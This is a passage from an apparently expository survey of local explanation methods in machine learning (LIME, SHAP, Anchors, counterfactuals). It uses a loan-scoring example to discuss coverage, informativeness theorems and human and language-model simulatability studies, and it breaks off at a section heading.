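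A case on the outer sphere can be explained with a ball and a linear classifier, which divides the ball with a flat cut. Because the spheres are curved and the gaps between them are very thin, the cut can pass between two spheres only over a small patch. Elsewhere, most points are on the same side of the cut as their nearest neighbour on the next sphere. The two points belong to different classes, so the classifier gets one of them wrong.

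In any ball that isn't tiny, the classifier gets at least a third of the points on some pair of neighbouring spheres wrong, and that pair makes up at least half of the data in the ball. The local loss is therefore at least 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A lower loss requires a ball so small that its local mass is at most 3^(1−d). This bound falls quickly as d grows because the surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, so shrinking a small patch to a third of its width divides its area by 3^(d−1).

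| Dimensions d | Largest local mass if the local loss is below 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 (11%) |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 (0.005%) |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.16 billion |

The proof assumes at least five dimensions, so the row for three only shows what the formula gives.

The example is unlike any ordinary dataset, since in ten dimensions the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than three millionths of the radius. An explanation based on distance from the centre would also cover everything, because the class depends only on that distance. The theorem therefore concerns a poor match between one kind of explanation and one model. Havasi's boxes, which held 53% of a cluster with ten features, suggest that better-matched regions can be much larger, although those data were simulated too.

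Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar problems with real images. They didn't measure this, but they argue plausibly that a map of the important pixels in one photo gives very little information about any other photo. Anchors for images have a related problem. The method keeps some parts of a photo and pastes other images over the rest, so a rule can cover many of these composites but almost no real photos. For a photo of a beagle, the composites included dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies.

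### Regions that nobody states

Unlike a rule, LIME's list of weights doesn't show where it applies. For SHAP, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg find it unclear what the region would be. Dasgupta and colleagues had the same difficulty with both methods and analysed only the methods' consistency, because assessing sufficiency requires knowing which other cases an explanation applies to.

The reader then has to guess which other inputs the explanation applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues show a LIME explanation of a sentence containing "not bad", in which the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction. A reader might expect "not" to do the same in other sentences, but in "not good" it doesn't. The anchor for the first sentence is the pair "not" and "bad", which makes clear that the rule needs both words.

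The researchers also simulated readers who assumed that each LIME explanation applied to every case. These readers predicted the model's decisions correctly only 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A second group of simulated readers made a prediction only when LIME's formula gave a confidence above a cut-off. The researchers used the test data to set this cut-off so that these readers were as precise as readers of anchors. LIME then covered more cases than Anchors for boosted trees on the Adult data (20% against 10%), but fewer on the loan data (9% against 28%).

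LIME's explanations were therefore not always narrower than anchors, but they lacked the cut-off, which varied between 67% and 91% and which a real reader couldn't have known. An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model. When nobody states the region an explanation applies to, this can be far from the share of cases it really covers. Applicant B, for example, thought A's explanation applied to them too.

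Researchers have tried to work out where an existing explanation holds. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) search for the largest cube around a case in which the explanation stays accurate enough. In one of their tests, the explanation got the effect of every feature slightly wrong. These errors added up, so the cube shrank as the number of features grew. Each feature could vary by 1 in either direction when there was only one, by 0.1 when there were ten and by 0.01 when there were a hundred. On real data, the cubes for LIME explanations were typically much larger than those for SHAP.

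Havasi and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to get even close to the largest possible box can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their formula gives 252 queries for ten features and about 155 million for thirty. They settle for a large box that passes a statistical test, which is still useful for catching misleading explanations. When the surrogate ignored a feature that was important to the model, the box was much narrower along that feature than when the model ignored it too. But both groups measure regions by size, so a lender would still have to count how many of its customers fall inside.

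### Whether one applicant needs coverage

An applicant who only wants to check their file for errors doesn't need to know how many other people the explanation covers, because the check requires no information about anyone else.

The reply is weaker when A wants to plan, because A's file will change. If A's income slips to 29 during a year of saving, savings of 10 will no longer be enough. A would be better off knowing that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 30, savings between 10 and 30 and debts of at most 10. This rule covers 19% of the population, but its value to A depends on whether it covers the files A is likely to have next year, and the input distribution P is a poor guide to which files those are.

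Low coverage also makes an explanation hard for A to check. If it applies only to A's file with savings of 10, A cannot test it against other applicants' decisions and would have to save for a year and apply again to find out whether it is true.

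## What an explanation reveals about other cases

Suppose we know only that the loan model refuses applicant A and would approve A with savings of 10. Applicant C earns 31 and has the same savings and debts as A. We can't infer anything about C's score from these facts alone, because a model that fits both could give C any score. We would also need an assumption about how much the score can change from one applicant to the next.

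### How far A's refusal extends

The simplest assumption is a speed limit. A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its score never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Near A, the score is income + 2 × savings. It rises fastest when savings grow twice as much as income, gaining √(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 points per unit of straight-line distance. A is 10 points short, so the lender must also refuse anyone less than 10/√5 ≈ 4.47 from A. C is only 1 away, so C can expect a refusal. A's closest counterfactual guarantees the same radius, but this calculation needs only A's score and the score's maximum rate of increase, without any search.

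The limit of √5 doesn't hold for the whole loan model. For someone who earns 30 and has low debts, the score drops from 90 to about 30 when savings go from 30 to 30.001. That is a rate of about 60,000 points per unit of savings, and a smaller step would give a higher rate, so no value of L works everywhere.

If A had savings of 20, A would score 70, which is 20 points more than necessary. Someone who assumed √5 everywhere would conclude that everyone within 20/√5 ≈ 8.94 of that input gets a loan. But an applicant with an income of 30, savings of 20 and debts of 11 is only 6 away and scores 40, which is too low for a loan. This can't be predicted from A's score or explanation.

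### Which models an explanation rules out

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a general test. They start from a class F of models that the observer considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions, or all differentiable functions (those with a well-defined slope everywhere). Learning the prediction for the input x₀ narrows the class to

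F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = { g in F_predict : the explanation is also correct for g at x₀ }

An explanation is trivial if the two sets are the same. For example, an explanation is trivial if it only repeats the prediction, or if someone invents it without looking at the model, such as by naming the applicant's largest number.

Ruling out a few models isn't enough, because those that remain may still behave in every possible way on other inputs. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how complex the two sets are, using a standard measure from learning theory called Rademacher complexity. Draw n random inputs and flip a coin for each, writing σ_i = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the function in the class whose outputs best match the flips:

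R_n(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) × Σ_i σ_i g(x_i) ]

"Sup" means the best match that functions in the class can reach, and E averages over the random inputs and flips. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any flips has a complexity of 1. A class with a single function has a complexity of 0, since a fixed function matches random flips no better than it mismatches them. An explanation is informative if

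R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

To work this out for A, let F contain every possible way of approving (+1) or refusing (−1) applicants. The population is the same as before, with incomes from 20 to 60 and savings and debts of up to 20.

| What A hears | Complexity of the remaining class |
|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 1 |
| "Savings of 10 would have been enough" | 1 |
| The closest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 0.977 |
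| "We refuse anyone with income below 35 and savings below 7.5" | 0.859 |

The sentence about savings fixes the decision at one more input, which a random draw has zero probability of selecting. The closest counterfactual fixes the decision for the 2.3% of applicants inside A's ball. Every remaining model refuses these applicants, so none can match a coin flip that assigns them "approve", and the complexity falls by 0.023. In this class, the fall always equals the share of applicants whose decision the explanation fixes.

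The example also shows that the definition sets a low threshold, since the fall from 1 to 0.977 counts as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only whether an explanation gives information, and they leave measuring how much to later work.

Their results depend heavily on the class:

| Explanation | Not informative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slopes that change gradually |
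| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Even trees of any depth and all differentiable functions |
| Rule with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule with precision 1 and positive coverage | – | Even trees of any depth |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |

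### What a slope reveals

A model's gradient at an input is the list of the model's slopes there, one per feature. At A, the slopes are 1 for income, 2 for savings and 0 for debts. Günther and colleagues study gradients because LIME and several other methods approximate them.

If the observer knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. A score of 40 and slopes of 1, 2 and 0 fit only one linear function, so the complexity drops to zero.

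Now suppose the model is only almost linear. Its score always stays within 0.01 of some linear formula but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The slope at A then depends on where A falls on a wiggle and could be 500 or −500. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients aren't informative over this class of models, even though a linear formula would predict every score to within 0.01.

The proof for all differentiable functions uses a similar idea. We start with a function that matches the coin flips as well as possible. The random inputs almost certainly leave a small gap around x₀. We can bend the function inside that gap until it has the required slope at x₀, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The new function agrees with the explanation and matches the flips equally well, so the explanation hasn't reduced the complexity. A similar argument works for polynomials of any degree.

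The construction fails if the class doesn't allow sharp bends. Limiting the slope isn't enough, because a slope within the limit can still change abruptly. The class also needs a limit β on how quickly the gradient changes:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β × ‖x − y‖

At a distance d from A, the score can then exceed the straight-line forecast by at most (β/2) × d². A can be sure of a refusal at that distance as long as 40 + √5 × d + (β/2) × d² stays below 50.

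| β | A can be sure of a refusal within | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 4.47 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.55% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.002% |

Gradients are formally informative in every row, but with β = 100, the guarantee holds only within £430 of A's file and covers one applicant in 50,000. Günther and colleagues leave open which values of β allow explanations that are useful in practice. They note that a model with a low β need not be crude, since other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

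### Counterfactuals, rules and SHAP values

A weak counterfactual gives the observer the decision at one more input. A class rich enough to match any n coin flips can usually match that extra decision as well. This is why weak counterfactuals aren't informative over continuous functions, differentiable functions or trees of any depth.

In a class of shallow trees, a tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves, the end points that each hold one prediction. The original prediction uses one leaf and the extra decision, the counterfactual, uses another, so one fewer is available for matching coin flips. For K = 3, this removes one of the seven leaves that remain after the original prediction. For K = 20, it removes one of more than a million, but that still counts as informative.

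Weak counterfactuals are also informative over Lipschitz functions if the lender reveals the new score as well as the new decision. A score well above the threshold can't fall below it within a short distance, so nearby inputs are also approved. But with savings of 10, A's score is exactly 50, right at the threshold, so the Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee anyone else's decision. Searches for the smallest sufficient change tend to end at such borderline inputs.

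Closest counterfactuals and perfectly precise rules are not subject to these limits because they fix the model's decision across a whole region. If a random input falls in that region and the coin flip assigns it the opposite decision, no model consistent with the explanation can match that assignment, whatever class of models the observer started with.

A rule with a precision of 99% doesn't have this effect when the trees can be any depth. A deep tree can put each of the n random inputs inside the region in its own tiny leaf, give each leaf any decision, and still agree with the rule on 99% of the region.

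The conclusion of Günther and colleagues that common explanations "do not provide any tangible information whatsoever" about complex models seems too harsh for such rules. If a lender truthfully says that it refuses 99% of applicants who meet certain conditions, then a random applicant who meets them has a 99% chance of refusal under every model that fits the statement, which is useful information about other cases. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this because it is calculated by choosing the best-matching function after seeing the random inputs, whereas a real lender's model doesn't adapt to whoever applies next. The conclusion is more convincing for a weak counterfactual, which doesn't even give a probability for anyone else.

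The result is no better for SHAP, even though SHAP averages the model's scores over much of the population. A's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with A, such as an income of exactly 30. Random applicants almost never share one, so a deep tree can give them scores that match any coin flips and still give A the required SHAP values.

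The result holds even for additive models in which each feature's curve can have any number of steps. In such models, a SHAP value is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average, and researchers usually regard this as the ideal case for SHAP. But the value reflects only one point on the feature's curve, and the curve can jump anywhere else.

### Explanations that include a region

An observer can ask the lender to guarantee that the model is smooth near one applicant, rather than assume that it is smooth everywhere. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a number δ such that the gradients at any two inputs within r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. δ plays the same role as β in the table above, but only within that radius. Locally stable gradients are informative over the class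 of all differentiable functions with a limited slope, while the gradient alone is not.

In a 2026 follow-up, Günther and colleagues apply the same idea to counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual stable if the model approves everyone in some box around the changed input, and stable around the original input if the model refuses everyone in some box around the applicant but would approve them all after the same change. They prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative, and that a counterfactual with neither isn't informative over rich classes unless it comes with some other guarantee.

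A's counterfactual "savings of 10" has neither kind of stability, because it scores exactly 50 and the lender would refuse an applicant who earned even a pound less. "Savings of 11" has both kinds. The lender approves everyone with an income above 29, savings between 10.5 and 29 and debts below 10. It refuses everyone with an income between 29 and 31, savings between 4.5 and 5.5 and debts below 10, but would approve any of them if they had 6 more in savings. Raising A's savings target by £1,000 therefore gives a statement that C can use too.

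For SHAP values, stability means that each feature's value changes by no more than a stated amount within a region. Because the values add up to the score minus a constant, the score can't change by more than the sum of those amounts. If each of A's three SHAP values varies by at most 3, every score in the region lies between 31 and 49, and the lender refuses everyone there. A claim of stability rules something out only if the region contains some share of the population and the amounts are small enough.

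A stable region can still be too small to matter, so the lender has to state its size, as in the "explanation cards" that Günther and colleagues propose.

### Equal SHAP values, opposite advice

Researchers have also studied whether an explanation can be used to answer a specific question, such as whether an applicant should increase or decrease a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods whose values add up in the same way as SHAP's. The methods are also linear, which here means that if features don't interact, each gets the value it would have on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input.

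Even in a model with one feature, a SHAP value doesn't show how changing the feature would change the score. Suppose two lenders score applicants on savings alone, savings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and applicant A has 5. One lender's score is 35 + savings, and the other's is 45 − savings. Both give A a score of 40, which is also the average score, so A's SHAP value is 0 in both cases. But saving more would raise A's score with the first lender and lower it with the second. If the first lender then adds 10 points for everyone with savings above 8, the average score rises to 42 and A's SHAP value falls to −2, although the scores of A and applicants with similar savings stay the same.

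Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a rich enough class of models, any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any attribution value. A test based only on the attribution therefore cannot reliably tell two local behaviours apart. If a test correctly identifies rising models with a worst-case probability of p, its worst-case probability of correctly identifying falling ones is at most 1 − p, which a weighted coin toss also achieves. The class is rich enough if it includes certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

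Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with SHAP values near zero had no effect on the survival result. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't justify this conclusion on its own.

The failure also occurs in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family f(x) = a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the population, the SHAP value at x = 1 and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

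The plain gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes because it measures the slope directly. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times, which again relies on a limit, L, on how fast the output can change. Suppose L = 1 and a feature changes the output by 0.01 somewhere in a range of width 0.05. The output must then differ from its original value on a stretch about 0.02 wide, so each random query has a 40% chance of landing there. Five queries have a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of finding the effect. For ten features at once, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

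### Borrowing a neighbour's explanation

When B uses A's explanation, B in effect uses a formula made for someone else. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, measured how well this works on average. Pick a random case x, then a nearby input x′, and use the explanation g made for x′ to predict the model's score for x:

MNF = E_x E_x′ [ (f(x) − g_x′(x))² ]

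The name stands for "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity", and a lower value is better. A's formula overestimates B's score by 7.5, which adds 7.5² = 56.25 to the average.

Li and colleagues consider methods that fit all their local formulas to the same m real cases. Such formulas can overfit, which means that they match those cases but not new ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

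MNF on new cases ≤ MNF on the m cases + ρ × R(G)

R(G) is the Rademacher complexity of the simple formulas, and it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all identical and √m if none overlap.

With 10,000 cases, ρ/√m is 0.01 if all the neighbourhoods are the same and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In a simple setting where each neighbourhood holds 1% of the population, ρ is 10 and the ratio is 0.1. So low coverage weakens the guarantee that explanations will hold for new cases. Intuitively, as Nagarajan and Li (2021) explain in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a formula for a tiny neighbourhood is fitted to very few cases. Widening the neighbourhood adds cases but makes it harder for a simple formula to fit the model.

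A related bound limits the model's own error on new data to at most a constant times the sum of its training error, the MNF and the same kind of overlap term. Models that simple formulas can describe over wide neighbourhoods therefore have better guarantees of predicting well. This fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple.

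Li and colleagues tested neural networks on several standard tabular datasets. With well-chosen neighbourhood widths, ρ grew roughly like m^0.2, much more slowly than √m, and the MNF did not rise sharply. On most datasets, wider neighbourhoods also narrowed the gap between the cases used for fitting and new cases. But the bound covers only the average over all cases, so B could still be one of the people for whom a borrowed formula fails.

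With images and other data that have very many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bound becomes useless. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for a related point by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, that accurate local explanations typically need extremely small regions. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the average error of local explanations is never larger than that of a global explanation of the same complexity. However, this result covers only error inside the region, so it doesn't help people outside it.

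### A reason for one decision

Günther and colleagues themselves raise the objection that A's explanation is meant for A, not C. Its purpose is to give A a reason for one decision, so it shouldn't matter what it reveals about the rest of the model. They acknowledge that people often advertise explanation methods in this way.

They reply that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge the quality of a method if every explanation stands alone. They add that all the practical methods query the model at other inputs. Gradients, rules and counterfactuals depend on the model's behaviour near the applicant, and SHAP depends on its behaviour across slices through the whole population. Since that behaviour affects the explanation, the explanation must rule out some models.

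This shows that an explanation uses information about other inputs, but not that A needs to learn anything about those inputs from it. The objection succeeds here, because A can use the sentence about savings of 10 to contest an error in the file, even though that sentence isn't informative in the formal sense.

It fails when the explanation claims to give a reason. "We refused you because your savings were too low" suggests that more savings would help A and that low savings also count against similar applicants. If neither were true, the sentence would hardly give a reason. Anyone who defends local explanations as reasons therefore has to accept some test of what they imply about other cases, even if Rademacher complexity isn't the right one.

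### Models that people train

An explanation that isn't informative over all differentiable functions could still be useful for the models that people train. Training favours some functions in a class over others, and an observer may know which algorithm the lender used. The framework of Günther and colleagues can account for such knowledge by starting from a smaller class, but applicants rarely have it. How informative explanations are about ordinary trained models is therefore partly an empirical question.

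Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three sets of images. They took 20 test cases from each dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction gave the higher output and whether the feature had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, which would help methods that rely on slopes.

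These results count against reading a single SHAP value as advice, but SHAP values can still contain information about a trained model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions from their explanations. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real datasets. For each feature, they sorted the cases explained with SHAP into up to 20 groups by the feature's value, averaged its SHAP values in each group, and joined the averages into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read one number off each feature's curve and added the numbers up, fitting only a constant.

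On the real datasets, SHAP reproduced the models' predictions better than LIME, partial dependence or ALE. To check that the explanations themselves were responsible, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging directly to the models' predictions. Averaging the predictions did worse than every explanation method.

The two experiments are compatible because they tested different uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues used one value to predict how one person's output would change, whereas Selbæk and Hammer combined the values of many people to predict the outputs of new ones. SHAP can therefore be uninformative about a huge class of models and still be useful for the models people train, although a single SHAP value is often useless for deciding what to change.

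Even the combined curves miss interactions between features, such as the one between savings and debts in the loan model. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model, and everything it misses is due to interactions.

An explanation method may also collect too little information about the model. LIME and a common version of SHAP learn about a model by hiding random sets of features and recording the outputs. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats these queries as a communication channel with limited capacity, and argues that they may fail to recover a simple, valid explanation even when one exists. If so, assuming that the model is simple does not guarantee that the method will find the right explanation.

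## Experiments on predicting new cases from an explanation

The most direct way to find out what an explanation reveals about other cases is to show it to people and ask them to predict the model's output in those cases. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They used two tests adapted from a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

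In forward simulation, observers study cases with explanations and then predict the model's outputs for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how much it helps an observer predict the model's outputs for altered inputs.

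### Measuring the gain

The basic measure compares how often the observer is right with and without explanations:

gain = Acc_with − Acc_without

An observer who is already right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest possible gain and call the result the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

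NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means that the explanations misled the observer.

The result depends heavily on which altered inputs are used. Suppose an observer knows that the lender refused applicant A (income 30, savings 5, debts 5) and must predict its decisions on five altered versions of A's application. Without an explanation, the observer predicts refusal every time. After hearing "With savings of 10, you would have been approved", the observer predicts approval whenever savings are at least 10.

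| Altered versions of A | Right without the sentence | Right with it | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 8, 12, 15, 20 and 25 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Savings of 8; savings of 12; savings of 35; savings of 12 with debts of 15; income of 35 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −100% |

The sentence is equally true in both tests. It gives a perfect result in the first because all five inputs lie on the part of A's savings curve where more savings help, but it doubles the observer's errors in the second.

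A badly designed test can also make explanations look better than they are. LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's prediction, so observers tested on the explained case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same cases for explaining and for testing. Observers who know the subject may also not need an explanation. If a model is right 90% of the time, they can predict it well by giving the correct answer. If observers can skip cases, a method whose explanations cover few cases may score well, because observers will predict only the cases they feel sure of.

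Hase and Bansal kept the test cases separate from the explained ones, balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, and required participants to make a prediction for every case. They also compared showing examples with explanations to showing the same examples without them, because people can learn a lot about a model just from seeing its outputs.

### What people learn from explanations

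Ribeiro and colleagues introduced rules called anchors in 2018 and reported that people using them predicted a model's behaviour on unseen cases more precisely and with less effort than people using linear explanations or none. But participants didn't have to make a prediction for every case, so the higher precision doesn't necessarily mean that they could predict more of the model's behaviour.

Hase and Bansal's stricter test gave less encouraging results. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected more than 2,100 predictions. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted income brackets in the Adult census data. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations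 and repeated the predictions.

Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, prototypes, decision-boundary explanations, or a combination of all four. Prototypes show the most similar case the model has stored, and decision-boundary explanations show the steps from the input to a counterfactual. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

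| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on census records and prototypes on altered cases, are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so this is weak evidence even for those two methods. The study was also too small to measure effects precisely or to rule out useful gains from the other methods. LIME's 11.3-point gain, for example, has a confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points.

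The students rated the combined explanations among the best, although these didn't clearly improve their predictions on either dataset. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no sign that an explanation's rating predicted how much it helped students with altered cases.

### Overrated understanding

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied how people without technical training form an idea of how a whole model works from explanations of single predictions. They showed SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like display to 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers in unmoderated ones. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to show it.

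One cause may be that people fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested how well people understood both the information given in an explanation and the information missing from it. With the explanations they found easiest, including plots of the decision surface, participants understood the given information well but the missing information poorly. They found counterfactuals harder to understand and not detailed enough, although researchers often praise counterfactuals for being simple.

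*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether written explanations from a system that answers questions about pictures helped people diagnose the system's limitations. The study manipulated some of the system's inputs. Even in this simple case, participants had trouble using the explanations to work out what the system could and couldn't do.

Satisfaction surveys are therefore a bad substitute for a prediction test. An explanation that covers only one application may feel complete to its reader, as A's did to applicant B.

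### Counterfactuals for a case, a region or a group

*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that early experiments on whether counterfactuals help people predict a model's outputs gave mixed results. Some had no comparison group, and many used too few people or test items. In two of the experiments, what participants said about the explanations didn't match how well the participants performed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count in which only 7% of the papers that proposed a counterfactual method had tested it on users.

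Röber and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Each person saw either no explanation, an importance score for each feature, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. In the loan example, an exact counterfactual would be "savings of 11", and one with ranges might include "savings between 10.5 and 29".

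In the first part, people saw the AI's price and the explanation while making their own estimate. Those who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those with no explanation, but those who saw exact counterfactuals or importance scores did not. In the second part, people saw only a house's features and had to predict the AI's price. The four groups didn't differ significantly on this task.

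Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve people's understanding of the model, but the second part of their study, which tests this better, showed no effect. In the first part, participants estimated prices while looking at the AI's answer. They tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so trusting it more would have been enough to improve their estimates. The ranges did increase trust. In the third part, people who had seen them let the AI decide significantly more often than people with no explanation, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better than exact values.

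*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared counterfactuals for single cases, counterfactuals that cover a group of similar cases, and a third version that added a hint. People's accuracy improved between training and testing in all three conditions. It improved only slightly more with the group versions, perhaps because people were already accurate during training and had little room to improve. Everyone saw counterfactuals of some kind, so practice could also account for part of the improvement.

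### Language models that explain their own answers

Language models can write explanations of their own answers that often sound convincing. Nobody can check these self-explanations against the model's true reasons, so researchers increasingly judge them by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. The observer is usually another language model, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply.

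Chen's group measured only how accurate observers were with the explanation, so the result included answers they could have guessed without it. They also had language models write the altered questions, and some of these were poor tests of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from that paper in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation couldn't reasonably have included.

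Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring NSG and taking altered inputs from real data. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would quit. Each altered input was another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five smaller or cheaper models as observers.

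| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2 | 71.5 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 80.3 | 8.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9 | 82.1 | 9.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
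| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 | 81.8 | 9.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 9.3 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |
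| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Every model's explanations helped on average. The smallest models' explanations were the least useful, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations weren't consistently more useful. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only about 78%.

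The averages include some very misleading explanations. For ten models that the researchers checked, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Observers could not have foreseen the second decision from the stated principle.

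Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This reduced the NSG from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, and by less in the other four families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But in every family, about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

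### People and language models as observers

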